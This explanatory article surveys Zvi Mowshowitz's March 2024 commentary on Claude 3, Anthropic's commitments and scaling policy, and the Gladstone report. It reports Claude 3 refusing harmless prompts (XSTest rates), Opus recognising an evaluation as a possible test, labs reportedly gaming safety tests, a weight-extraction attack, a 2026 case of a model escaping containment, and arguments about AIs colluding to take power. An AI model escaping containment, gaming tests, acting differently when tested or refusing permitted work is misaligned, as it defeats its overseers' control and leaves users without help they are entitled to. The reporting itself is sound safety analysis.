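# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI Commentary in March 2024: Claude 3, the Gladstone Report, the EU AI Act and Inflection

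## Mowshowitz, his weekly posts and the events of March 2024

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who publishes long, opinionated commentary on artificial intelligence on his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He used to play the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and work as a trader, and he now runs Balsa Research, a small non-profit that wants Congress to repeal two old shipping laws. During the Covid-19 pandemic he wrote regular roundups of the news and the evidence, and in February 2023 he began a similar weekly series on AI. He publishes the posts on Substack, on a WordPress copy of the blog and on LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about the risks of advanced AI for many years. He still writes the series in late 2026, and he publishes five or more long posts a week, according to the notes to *Pick Your Poison*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

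Mowshowitz wrote at length about four events in March 2024. Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, released a family of language models called Claude 3. Gladstone AI, a small consultancy, published a report on AI risk that the US State Department had commissioned. The European Parliament voted for the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, the start-up that made the chatbot Pi.

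### How a weekly post works

In *AI #57*, Mowshowitz explained the series to newcomers, whom he expected that day because the *New York Times* had just published his op-ed online about where AI models get their political leanings. He wrote that the weekly post covers everything happening in AI, from what it can do for people now, which he calls "mundane utility", to the dangers that future systems might pose to humanity. Since few people will read all of a very long post, he bolds the sections he thinks most important in the contents list and invites readers to choose among them. He had also wanted to call that week's post "AI Doomer Dark Money Astroturf Update", but decided against it because new readers would be there.

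Mowshowitz's post of 14 March, *AI #55*, follows his usual order, under 26 headings. It starts with practical uses: what language models do well, how to prompt them, what people had been getting out of Claude 3, and where the models are no help. Next come copyright, image generation and jobs (under the regular heading "They Took Our Jobs"), then job openings, product launches and company news. Regulation has its own section, "The Quest for Sane Regulations". Later sections cover rhetoric (how people argue about AI risk), espionage and computer security, and alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend). Two headings near the end cover people who are worried about AI killing everyone and people who are not, and the post closes with jokes. The order runs roughly from the present to the far future, so a reader who stops halfway gets the product news but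 misses most of what Mowshowitz thinks matters.

Within a section he usually quotes somebody, often from Twitter, and then gives a verdict. The 14 March post, for example, discussed Albania's use of OpenAI's tools to speed up its entry into the EU. Mowshowitz quoted a user who begged governments not to write their laws with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model. He thought the model was plainly worth having as an aid to translating thousands of pages of EU law, but that handing it the whole job with no expert checking the result would be "utter madness".

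Mowshowitz's verdicts sometimes run to several pages, as in *AI #56*, where he responded to the economist Noah Smith. Smith had argued that people will keep well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better at everything, because computing power will always be scarce and will go to its most valuable use. In his example, a unit of computing power produces $1,000 of value when the AI works as a doctor, compared with $200 for a human doctor, but $2,000 when the AI works as an engineer. The AI therefore does the engineering and the human keeps seeing patients. Mowshowitz accepted the economics but disputed the premise that computing power would be scarce enough. The human keeps the job only if buyers bid the price of that unit up to nearly $2,000, and he put its current price at about three cents. The price would have to rise more than sixty-thousandfold, even though chips and algorithms were getting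 more efficient every year.

Writing this fast produces mistakes, some of which were visibly corrected. In early March An Qu, a user of Claude 3, reported having taught the model Circassian, a language of the Caucasus, from a list of examples. A week later Mowshowitz reported that the claim had been retracted because Claude already knew the language. He also revised a section about an experiment in which forecasters sceptical of AI risk and people worried about it had tried to persuade one another. By one account the sceptics expected AI to become more powerful than humanity in 2450, and the worried group in 2045. Mowshowitz thought anyone who believed 2450 was not serious. Ted Sanders, who had taken part, then explained in the comments that the question was when AI would dominate people at least as completely as people dominated other species in 2023. Mowshowitz granted that this made the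 late date more reasonable, though he still disagreed with it. Under the LessWrong copy of *AI #56*, a reader reported that a remark the post quoted from a keynote by the chip maker Nvidia did not appear in the transcript, even in similar words, and got no answer. The series is first-hand evidence of what Mowshowitz thought, but second-hand evidence at best of what Anthropic, the Parliament or Microsoft did.

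Mowshowitz moved subjects into their own posts mainly because of length. In *AI #54* he called Claude 3 the big news of the week, but he had already given it a full post the day before. He had also moved a long exchange with Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, into a post titled "Read the Roon". The following week he held back Devin, a new AI coding agent, and the 285-page Gladstone report, which he wanted to read carefully. He remarked that the post was still among his longest. He gave the AI Act only a few paragraphs, most of them about a politician's speech, and said he had read only part of the bill.

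### What he thought about AI

In his last weekly post of March 2024, Mowshowitz wrote that he used the AI models of the day constantly and regretted not using them more, and he was baffled by a journalist who could find almost nobody who did. He did not think these models were very dangerous, but he feared what would come later and how soon it would come.

Mowshowitz expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as people across the board, within a couple of decades, perhaps much less. When the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that nobody knew what the world would look like in twenty years, Mowshowitz agreed, and added that nobody knew whether there would be a human world at all. But when Elon Musk predicted an AI smarter than any single human by the following year, Mowshowitz offered to add $100,000 to a pool of bets against it. Andrew Ng, a well-known machine-learning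 researcher, expected AGI to come slowly, and cited a study that traced many apparent leaps in ability to the researchers' choice of metric. Mowshowitz conceded that progress is smoother than product launches make it look, but still thought the steps could come very fast once AI systems did much of the work of improving AI.

People in this debate use "catastrophic" and "existential" for risks of very different severity. Mowshowitz uses Anthropic's definition of a *catastrophic* risk, which is a risk of at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. A bad industrial accident could meet that definition, and the world would recover from it. An *existential* risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future.

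Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 10 percent chance that an AI malfunction would cause a catastrophe of that size by 2032. Mowshowitz thought this low but warned about the wording, since the question counted only cases where the AI behaved unexpectedly. He predicted that the first disasters would not count because people would say afterwards that of course the AI would do that, or that somebody could have prevented it. He gave no number for existential risk in that post, and wrote only that the risk is very high even on the most sceptical view he considered sane. He did think the odds had improved a little, because progress looked likely to be slower than the overnight change he and others had once feared, and smaller disasters might come first and serve as warnings.

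The 14 March post covers a dispute over whether capable machines would threaten humanity's existence. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on AI forecasting, pointed out that much power-seeking is harmless: a person who builds a successful company gains power and also benefits the customers. He argued that people should fear the predatory kind, and that in a world with many AIs, each would want protection from the others and so would have the same reason as people to uphold the rule of law. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, replied that such a law need not cover humans. Very intelligent machines could agree to respect the property of every party strong enough to bargain at the time, and could check one another's good faith by reading one another's code, which is impossible with humans. Barnett answered that this would be different if power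 shifted gradually. Mowshowitz sided with Yudkowsky on simpler grounds. He doubted that existing law would protect people even if it stayed in force, and could not see why it would adapt in their favour once AIs held all the power. No experiment could settle the dispute in 2024, and much of it depends on the pace of change, which Mowshowitz and Ng also disagreed about.

Both men were discussing a *loss of control*, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. That worry is why Mowshowitz felt so strongly about *open weights*. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it acquires in training, and a developer who publishes them lets anyone run the model or alter it. Supporters have good reasons to like this, since researchers can study the model and a firm can run it on its own machines without sending private data to a supplier. But the developer cannot take the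 weights back, and anyone with modest skill can train the safety measures out. When Musk's company xAI announced that it would publish its model Grok, Mowshowitz expected no serious misuse, since Grok was probably no better than models already available. He objected to the habit of publishing weights, because each release supports an ecosystem of people who will expect the next one, and he believed that one day a model would be dangerous.

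Another item in the post illustrates the difference. Researchers had found a way to extract one layer of a closed model by sending it ordinary queries, and doing this for two of OpenAI's older models cost under $20. OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder, which they could do because they still controlled the models. A developer can't make that kind of fix after publishing a model's weights.

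On regulation, Mowshowitz wanted rules aimed at the largest training runs, the ones that produce *frontier models*: models at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Smaller developers and everyday uses he would mostly have left alone. The usual yardstick for such a rule is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. It is easy to estimate. During training a model reads text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, each parameter costs about two operations while the model makes its prediction, and about four more while the training software works out how to correct it. Hence the rule of thumb:

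training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Both the Gladstone report and the AI Act use *compute thresholds*, which are levels of training compute above which a rule applies, but the levels differ and the consequences are very different. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer can calculate this number before buying the computer time, and because very few companies could pay for a run of that size in 2024. The drawback is that algorithms improve, so a fixed amount of compute produces a more capable model each year.

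The alternative was to trust the companies' promises, and Mowshowitz had recent evidence of how well they kept them. Adam Jones had graded AI companies on their voluntary commitments to let outsiders report flaws in their models. Google and Nvidia got perfect scores, but the others did so poorly that a company could reach the top five just by listing an email address and answering messages sent to it. Mowshowitz called the commitment "the least you can do", though he acknowledged that failing to answer an email matters little if somebody reads it and acts on it.

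### The month in order

At the start of March, GPT-4 was almost a year old and no public model had clearly beaten it, though Google's best Gemini models were in the same class. A year without a new leader felt slow to people in the industry. On 16 March Simon Willison (2024), a programmer with a widely read blog, posted a remark by Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, who hoped everyone had enjoyed the rest because progress would not be this slow again for quite some time. Most people outside the industry had not noticed the competition. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who teaches people to use AI, reported that well under a fifth of every group he addressed, including in Silicon Valley, had tried a model as good as GPT-4.

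Claude 3 was released on 4 March. That day's AI News newsletter, *Claude 3 just destroyed GPT 4 (see for yourself)* (2024), reflects the excitement. Two days later, Mowshowitz's *On Claude 3.0* (2024) was more measured, placing Opus, the largest of the new models, in a similar class to GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced. The Gladstone report came out on the morning of 11 March. Covarrubias (2024) recommended it to the Effective Altruism Forum that same day in *AI Safety Action Plan*, after reading the summary and skimming the rest. Mowshowitz's own account, *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), reached LessWrong ten days later. He responded faster to the Microsoft news, which broke on a Tuesday and appeared in the introduction to his weekly post that Thursday.

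| Date (2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March | Anthropic releases Claude 3 |
| 6 March | Mowshowitz publishes "On Claude 3.0" |
| 7 March | AI #54, "Clauding Along" |
| 11 March | Gladstone AI publishes its report |
| 13 March | The European Parliament approves the AI Act, 523 votes to 46 |
| 14 March | AI #55, "Keep Clauding Along" |
| 19 March | Microsoft announces that Inflection's leaders and most of its staff are joining |
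| 21 March | AI #56, "Blackwell That Ends Well"; "On the Gladstone Report" appears on LessWrong |
| About 27 March | Claude 3 Opus passes GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena |
| 28 March | AI #57, "All the AI News That's Fit to Print" |

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that rates models based on users' blind choices between two answers. In mid-March, Opus and GPT-4 were tied within the margin of error. Mowshowitz reported that Opus had moved slightly ahead by March 28.

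## Claude 3: whether it beat GPT-4 and whether Anthropic broke its word

After Anthropic released Claude 3, people disagreed about whether Opus, the largest of the three models, was better than GPT-4, and about whether Anthropic had promised not to release a model that pushed the frontier forward. The first question affects the second because a model that only matched the year-old GPT-4 would not have pushed the frontier very far.

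### Test scores and first impressions

Anthropic's technical report, *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), puts Opus ahead of GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark, or standard set of test questions. The lead was tiny on some, such as MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (86.8 percent to 86.4), and large on others, such as HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks (84.9 percent to 67).

The result that most impressed people online was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In its hardest part, experts in the field agree on the answers but experts from other fields get them wrong, even with half an hour and internet access. Opus answered 50.4 percent correctly, compared with 35.7 percent for GPT-4. Mowshowitz compared this with 65 to 75 percent for people with a PhD in the subject (Anthropic gave a wider range, 60 to 80). He also reported that Opus reached 59 percent if it first saw five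 worked examples, but to get that figure Anthropic also asked each question 32 times and took the most common answer. With five examples and one try per question, Opus got 53.3 percent.

The weak point of the comparison was that Anthropic had mostly used the scores OpenAI published for the original GPT-4 in March 2023, and OpenAI had since released a stronger version, GPT-4 Turbo. A footnote acknowledged that researchers had reported higher scores for Turbo, using prompts that engineers had tuned for the tests. A LessWrong user then compared the published scores and found Turbo ahead of Opus on every benchmark that both had taken. These did not include GPQA, but Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum*, from June 2024, gives Turbo a GPQA score of 48.0 percent, which cuts Opus's lead from fifteen points to about two. The addendum does not identify the version of Turbo, so it may be one released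 after Opus.

Lech Mazur, another LessWrong user, tested the models on 267 Connections puzzles from the *New York Times*, a test that neither company had prepared for. In each puzzle, the player sorts sixteen words into four groups of four. Each model had one attempt at a puzzle, with partial credit, and Mazur tried three different prompts. GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus 27.3. Sonnet, the mid-sized Claude model, scored only 7.6, although it was close to the original GPT-4 on many of Anthropic's benchmarks.

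People who used Opus for their own work were mostly a little more positive than these numbers. Programmers and writers especially liked it. One LessWrong commenter had argued from the benchmarks that Opus did not substantially advance the frontier. After using it in place of GPT-4 for a day, he still thought so, but said it advanced the frontier "at least a little". Another found it more useful than GPT-4 but said it made up the contents of technical papers, then made up new things when asked to find the error. Two days after the release, Mowshowitz concluded that Opus could plausibly be the best model for many practical uses but was at most a modest improvement overall. He guessed that he would end up using Google's Gemini most.

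Opus also cost more than GPT-4 Turbo. *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic* (Willison, 2024) lists Opus at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30. Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, cost $0.25 and $1.25.

Earlier Claude models had annoyed users by refusing harmless requests, and Claude 3 did this much less. On XSTest, a set of about two hundred harmless prompts, Claude 2.1 wrongly refused 35.1 percent and Opus 9 percent. Mowshowitz welcomed the change but doubted Anthropic's idea of a correct refusal. He thought the company still blocked too many requests that were legal and merely looked bad, and that people refused this way go elsewhere, perhaps to a model that will also answer dangerous requests.

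An Qu's retracted claim to have taught Opus Circassian at first seemed well supported. The list of examples given to Opus held about 5,700 pairs of words and sentences in Russian and Circassian. GPT-4 failed at the same task, and Opus had seemed to fail without the list. Mowshowitz wondered whether the language was absent from the web, as An Qu believed, but concluded that the model probably had learned it from the examples. Opus could in fact translate Circassian, but it had not learned to do so from the list. Enis and Hopkins (2024), in *From LLM to NMT*, later found that Opus translated better than other language models and did well with languages that have little written material. They also found signs that Claude had seen one of the standard translation tests during training, so they built new tests, which confirmed its strength when translating into English.

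### What the Chatbot Arena lead meant

Chatbot Arena avoids the problem of leaked test questions, because users make up their own. LMSYS, the group that runs it, turns their votes into ratings on a scale borrowed from chess. The gap between two models' ratings gives the share of contests that the higher-rated model should win:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

With a gap of 100 points, the higher-rated language model should win about 64 percent of the time, since 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) is about 0.64. Under the Elo system, chess federations update a player's rating after each game. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the group had moved to the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the votes at once. This method suits language models whose abilities stay fixed, and it uses the same formula for the win rate.

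Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* gives the ratings from late March. The last column shows the formula's results for those ratings.

| Model | Rating | Votes | Expected win rate for Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1253 | 33,250 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 version | 1251 | 54,141 | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 version | 1248 | 34,825 | 50.7% |
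| GPT-4, original version | 1185 | 33,499 | 59.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1179 | 18,776 | 60.5% |

A two-point lead amounts to about three extra wins in a thousand contests, and each rating is an estimate with a margin of error. Earlier that month, LMSYS had introduced a rule, which Mowshowitz passed on to his readers, that one model ranks above another only if the bottom of its range is higher than the top of the other's. If the margin were five points either way, Opus would lie between 1248 and 1258, and the November Turbo between 1246 and 1256. Those ranges overlap, so the models would share a rank. LMSYS ranked all three leaders first, and TechSpot's *GPT-4 loses its position as "best" LLM to Claude-3 in LMSYS benchmark* (2024) described the result as a three-way tie despite its headline.

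Opus was clearly better than the GPT-4 of March 2023 and about level with the GPT-4 that OpenAI was selling a year later. Mowshowitz's early verdict was similar. The Arena measures which answer people prefer, so a confident wrong answer can win, but its results agree with the GPQA scores once Turbo is included. Opus's lead in the Arena was brief, and The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024) reported on 12 April that a new version of GPT-4 had retaken first place, though Opus still led on prompts of more than 500 tokens. The tie mattered more to the industry than which model ranked first. In *The king is dead* (2024), the programmer Willison found it reassuring that the best models no longer all came from OpenAI.

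### The pizza sentence and the talk of consciousness

Anthropic also tested whether the models could find one fact in a very long text. Its researchers hid a sentence among unrelated documents, up to 200,000 tokens in all, and asked a question that could be answered only from that sentence. Opus found it 99.4 percent of the time. In one run the documents were about programming, start-ups and finding work you love, and the hidden sentence was about the best pizza toppings (figs, prosciutto and goat cheese). Opus quoted the sentence, then added that it seemed out of place and that somebody might have put it there as a joke "or to test if I was paying attention".

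Alex Albert, a prompt engineer at Anthropic, publicised the reply. Live Science urged scepticism, since language models are very good at imitating human reactions. *The Claude 3 Model Family* said that artificial tests like this one may become less useful as models get better at recognising them. *Claude doesn't want to die*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, linked the reply to danger, arguing that a model would probably have to understand its own situation before it could threaten humanity. Mowshowitz took a similar view. Some people dismissed the reply because the training data is full of humans noticing odd situations, but he answered that this explanation is no comfort, since nobody is going to remove those examples from the data.

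Recognising a test does not require consciousness, but users soon got Opus to talk about consciousness too, and it sometimes described having feelings and fears. Mowshowitz thought it was almost certainly not self-aware. He thought a capable model trained on human writing would respond this way to certain prompts, and that Anthropic had not needed to add the behaviour deliberately.

Tolga Bilge, a commentator on AI, asked why Anthropic had not trained Claude to deny being conscious, as other companies had done with their chatbots. He suggested an oversight, a marketing tactic, or a wish for people to come to see AI as a form of life that deserves consideration. He did not think a model's statements about itself were much evidence either way. Yudkowsky agreed that Claude's talk of being conscious was very likely only imitation, but he objected to training a model to deny being a person when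 nobody knows whether it is one. He asked readers to imagine slave owners doing the same to slaves. Janus, a pseudonymous writer who experiments with language models, found it remarkable that anyone thought the lack of a trained denial needed explaining.

Mowshowitz was "not at all worried" that Claude 3 was conscious, though he would have been more concerned if it had raised the subject on its own. He too opposed training models to deny consciousness, and wrote that if a model would otherwise claim to be conscious, developers should perhaps not hide that. The strongest reason for this view is that a model trained to deny consciousness will do so whether or not it is conscious, so researchers lose any evidence its answer might have given them. At the time, such answers were very weak evidence anyway. Opus often claimed to be GPT-4, which Janus attributed to its having read a great deal of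 GPT-4's output and mistaken it for descriptions of itself. When the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked Opus whether it was still in training, it put the chance at 60 percent, but somebody else found that the number changed when the question was repeated.

### What Anthropic had promised

Many people who worry about AI risk believed that Anthropic would stay close behind the leading models without overtaking them, which would let it study powerful systems without speeding up the race. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about Anthropic's next model, recounts that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave Dustin Moskovitz the impression of a commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is a major funder of work on AI safety. The writer Gwern Branwen talked with Amodei in October 2022 and came away believing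 that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only the second-best. Others had heard much the same from people at the company or close to it, and the first two Claude models were weaker than GPT-4, which was consistent with the belief.

The case against Anthropic is that it benefited from this belief and did nothing to correct it. Safety-minded engineers may have joined the company, and others may have supported it, because they thought it was not racing. Meanwhile, in a leaked pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The launch announcement strengthened the case, because Anthropic advertised Opus as better than its peers, which meant that it was either pushing the frontier or advertising misleadingly.

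Anthropic's defenders replied that nobody could find the promise. Mowshowitz remembered hearing it many times but could not find a source either. An Anthropic employee wrote that before joining he had understood the strategy as thinking carefully about when to release, which is a much weaker commitment than never advancing the state of the art. Gwern saw no strict contradiction between the promise and the investor pitch, because a company can train the best model without selling access to it. Opus, released a year after GPT-4, was about as good as the version of GPT-4 then available, so it hardly counted as a meaningful advance.

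Anthropic did not rely on that last defence. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported asking the company and being told that it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond it.

The two sides agree on most of the facts but differ over whether a company is bound by an impression it never put in writing. Mowshowitz took a middle position, that Anthropic had perhaps kept to its exact words but had worked hard to imply something untrue. He wrote that a company determined to set an ideal example would have held back more, but not much more. Moskovitz and Gwern spoke with Amodei separately, and their accounts make it hard to attribute the impression entirely to wishful thinking. But a private impression is weaker than a public promise, and the evidence better supports a charge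 of misleading people than one of breaking a commitment.

A poll on LessWrong gave similar results. As Mowshowitz summarised it, voters strongly agreed that Anthropic's staff had implied they would not advance the frontier, but were split on whether this was any kind of commitment. They also strongly agreed that Anthropic had sped up AGI's arrival. A majority still thought the world was better off because the company existed, and voters saw a substantial chance that it would pause at some point. The voters were self-selected readers of one forum, and Anthropic had sought the trust of many of them.

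### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic did have a written commitment, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), which it adopted in September 2023. Under the policy, Anthropic tests each model for dangerous abilities and assigns it a level. Higher levels require stronger security and safeguards, and Anthropic must delay further scaling until the safeguards are ready. The policy did not require Anthropic to stay behind its competitors, which some readers realised only when Claude 3 came out.

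Opus was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic gave it five tasks that an AI acting on its own might need to do, such as writing a program that spreads itself between undefended computers. A task counted as passed if the model managed it in one attempt out of ten, and the warning line was passing at least half of the tasks. Opus failed at least three of the five. In biology, the warning line was non-experts answering questions relevant to weapons 25 percent more accurately with the model's help than with Google alone, and Anthropic found only a minor rise. Opus stayed at level 2, below the level that would have required stricter measures. Mowshowitz believed the result but thought the methods left too much room to fudge.

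A LessWrong commenter was more worried about what would happen when a model did cross a line. Anthropic would first do a "thorough analysis" of whether the test had been too strict, but the policy did not specify what this involved or who would do it. The company would be making this judgement while its profits depended on the answer. The computer-security tests also left a lot to judgement. Opus scored 30 percent on one task that involved finding a flaw in software, but Anthropic's advisers read the transcripts and were not concerned, because the model had needed substantial hints. They were probably right about Opus, and one such score was not enough to cross the line anyway, but a future decision of the same kind could be much closer.

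The argument over the frontier mattered to Mowshowitz because the RSP leaves so much to discretion that it works only if the people applying it share its purpose. If Anthropic honoured only the letter of its statements, he wrote, the RSP was "worth little".

### How his forecasts turned out

Mowshowitz also expected Claude 3 to speed up the race. He wrote that OpenAI was now under much more pressure to release GPT-5 quickly, or failing that something like a GPT-4.5. Within weeks OpenAI released the updated GPT-4 that retook first place in the Arena in April, though that update may already have been on its way. Even if the pressure was real, it did not bring GPT-5 quickly. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, seventeen months after Claude 3.

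His warning about the RSP has held up better. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The argument is serious, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it made the commitment and gained credit for it. On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the organisers cited the dropped commitments, and that the statement accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

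Twelve days later Anthropic slowed down anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The LessWrong voters who expected a pause some day were at least partly right.

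The delay is some evidence that Anthropic still cares about the purpose of the policy, since the company had given up its promise to pause alone and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The delay was also a small sacrifice compared with what the original commitment might have required. Smaller-scale research continues, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, December 2026).

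## The Gladstone report: its evidence and its proposed limits on training

A week after the release of Claude 3, Gladstone AI proposed that Congress set limits on training that no company could waive. Anthropic had set its own limits and could change them.

### What the State Department paid for

The department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation deals with chemical, biological and nuclear risks. In October 2022 it invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the list. Gladstone AI, a four-person firm that briefed officials on AI, won the $250,000 contract in November. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the firm's founders had spent months looking for a part of the government that would take the subject on. Officials had mostly agreed that the risks were serious but said that dealing with them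 was another department's job.

The Gladstone report, *Defense in Depth* (2024), by Edouard Harris, Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, draws on conversations with more than 200 people in governments, cloud companies, safety organisations and the leading AI labs. It is 161 pages long, excluding references, acknowledgements and appendices. The first page carries a notice that the views are the authors' own and not those of the State Department or the US government. However, Edouard Harris wrote in 2025 that they had met remarkable resistance behind the scenes to words such as "extinction" and even "AGI".

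Harris and colleagues described two dangers: loss of control and "weaponization", meaning the use of AI to design or carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks. They argued that competition makes both worse, because the first company to build AGI may collect most of the profits, so every lab has a strong reason to hurry and little immediate reason to spend money on safety. Poor security could also let a foreign government steal an American model and use it against the United States.

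The Gladstone report proposes five lines of effort. In the first one to three years, the executive branch would tighten controls on AI chips, set up an observatory to follow the field and impose temporary safeguards on developers. The government would also train officials, draw up contingency plans and fund safety research. Congress would then create a regulator with the power to license AI development, along with civil and criminal liability for harm. Finally, the United States would seek a treaty extending the safeguards abroad, with an international agency to check that countries complied.

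The Gladstone report acknowledged that some of its proposals might be flawed and that too much regulation could hurt innovation. It still recommended them because the worst outcome is extreme and irreversible, and nobody knows how likely it is or when it might come. It argued that a plan for such a danger needs several overlapping controls, in case one fails.

### Whether the interviews prove the danger

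The most widely repeated parts of the report were anonymous stories from inside the labs. Staff at one lab joked that its poor security was doing more for the AI of America's adversaries than the adversaries were. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* includes several other stories. One employee thought their lab could not contain an AGI, although the lab expected to build one soon. An expert with direct knowledge of another lab believed it was gaming its safety tests, which a developer can do by training a model on test questions the developer knows in advance.

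Mowshowitz already believed most of this before he read the report. His main complaint about this account was that Gladstone considered only loss of control through a failure of alignment. He thought people might also hand power to AI systems that worked exactly as intended, because competitors who did so would beat those who did not.

Mowshowitz nevertheless thought the report failed to persuade an informed sceptic. He counted only three insiders, out of some 200 people interviewed, who worried about whether the labs were prepared for a loss of control. A sceptic could reasonably assume that these were the three most worried people, telling their worst stories. He wanted to know what percentage thought their lab was unprepared. If security was as bad as the report claimed, he was also puzzled that nobody had reported a stolen model turning up, and guessed that no one had seriously tried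 to steal one yet.

Much of the rest was an appeal to authority. Gladstone cited eminent researchers who feared catastrophe and acknowledged others, such as Andrew Ng, who did not. Mowshowitz thought such a list shows the worry is respectable but gives people who already knew about it no reason to change their minds. On loss of control, he found links to arguments elsewhere instead of the argument itself. Krietzberg (2024), in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, noted that Gladstone plainly conceded there is no direct empirical evidence that a future AGI would behave dangerously, or that it would behave safely.

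Jeremie Harris defended the research in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. He said Gladstone had sought out executives and sceptics as well as worried researchers, and had asked government weapons experts to attack its analysis. He told TIME that many insiders feared losing their influence if they spoke publicly. That is a good reason to withhold their names, but Gladstone could have published how many insiders shared each worry without identifying anyone.

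The one figure the report did publish weakened its case further. In December 2023, Gladstone asked a few researchers at the leading labs how likely the world was to end up on a path to an AI catastrophe during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. Edouard Harris later put the number of respondents at "5-10" and called the 20 percent answer somewhat anomalous. VentureBeat reported one critic's remark that a Twitter poll would have been more representative.

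Mowshowitz would have called those numbers crazy as estimates of existential risk. For a catastrophe by Anthropic's definition, his own estimate was near the low end of the range, and he would not have bet against one at 26 to 1. He disliked the wording of the report's question, which was about "global and irreversible effects", because an election can have those. No AI disaster of that size is known to have happened in 2024, but that is also the likely outcome if the risk was 4 percent. The poll was weak evidence in any case, because it had so few respondents and such a vague question.

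Better data came later, when researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI for the period 2025 to 2030. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, which the researchers defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparable. MIT Sloan's summary adds that five risks stayed above 10 percent even if governments and companies took reasonable precautions. The categories overlap, so the probabilities should not be added together. These are still opinions, but readers can see how many people held them.

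Insiders have also become more open. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The same month, an OpenAI model broke out of containment during a test and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These events don't show how many insiders were worried in early 2024, but they make the warnings about containment much more credible than Gladstone's evidence did. There is now less reason to dismiss those warnings, even for sceptics who had good reason to find the report unconvincing.

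### The objections Gladstone left out

The Gladstone report responds to the objections that AI companies can be trusted to regulate themselves, that regulation could mean losing to China, and that a focus on catastrophic risk distracts from present harms. Mowshowitz found these responses mostly sound, but thought the report left out the best arguments against regulation.

Mowshowitz thinks the best argument against regulation is that governments do it badly. Interest groups rewrite a careful proposal as it passes through the legislature, officials apply it in unintended ways, and later governments extend it beyond its original purpose. The damage is very hard to undo. Anyone who wants a law should therefore compare the one they are likely to get, rather than the one they would write, with having no law at all. A related argument is that large companies learn to use the rules to their advantage,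 even rules that hurt them at first. Some people add that governments should wait until they know more, since bad rules tend to stay in place.

Mowshowitz accepted that the first argument often wins in other fields. He thought AI was an exception because doing nothing might allow an irreversible disaster, and because the proposed rules targeted only chips, data centres and the largest training runs. He also thought waiting was dangerous because people might not understand the problem until it was too late to stop it. If capable models spread before such rules were in place, he expected governments to end up policing every computer that could run or modify one, which would be far more intrusive than licensing a few companies.

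That last point should appeal to people who dislike regulation. But most of his reply assumes that the danger is real, which the sceptic disputes. He said little about companies capturing the regulator, beyond claiming that the alternative was worse.

### Where the limits should start

Mowshowitz thought tiers were the only sane way to regulate training. He wanted to "talk price", by which he meant accepting the form of a rule and bargaining over its strictness. The table compares Gladstone's numbers with his, in operations of training compute.

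| Tier | What it would mean | Gladstone | Mowshowitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The developer must test what the model can do | 10²³ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | The developer needs a licence and must protect the weights | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵, more likely 10²⁶ |
| 4 | Nobody may train the model | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ at the lowest, more likely 10²⁸ |

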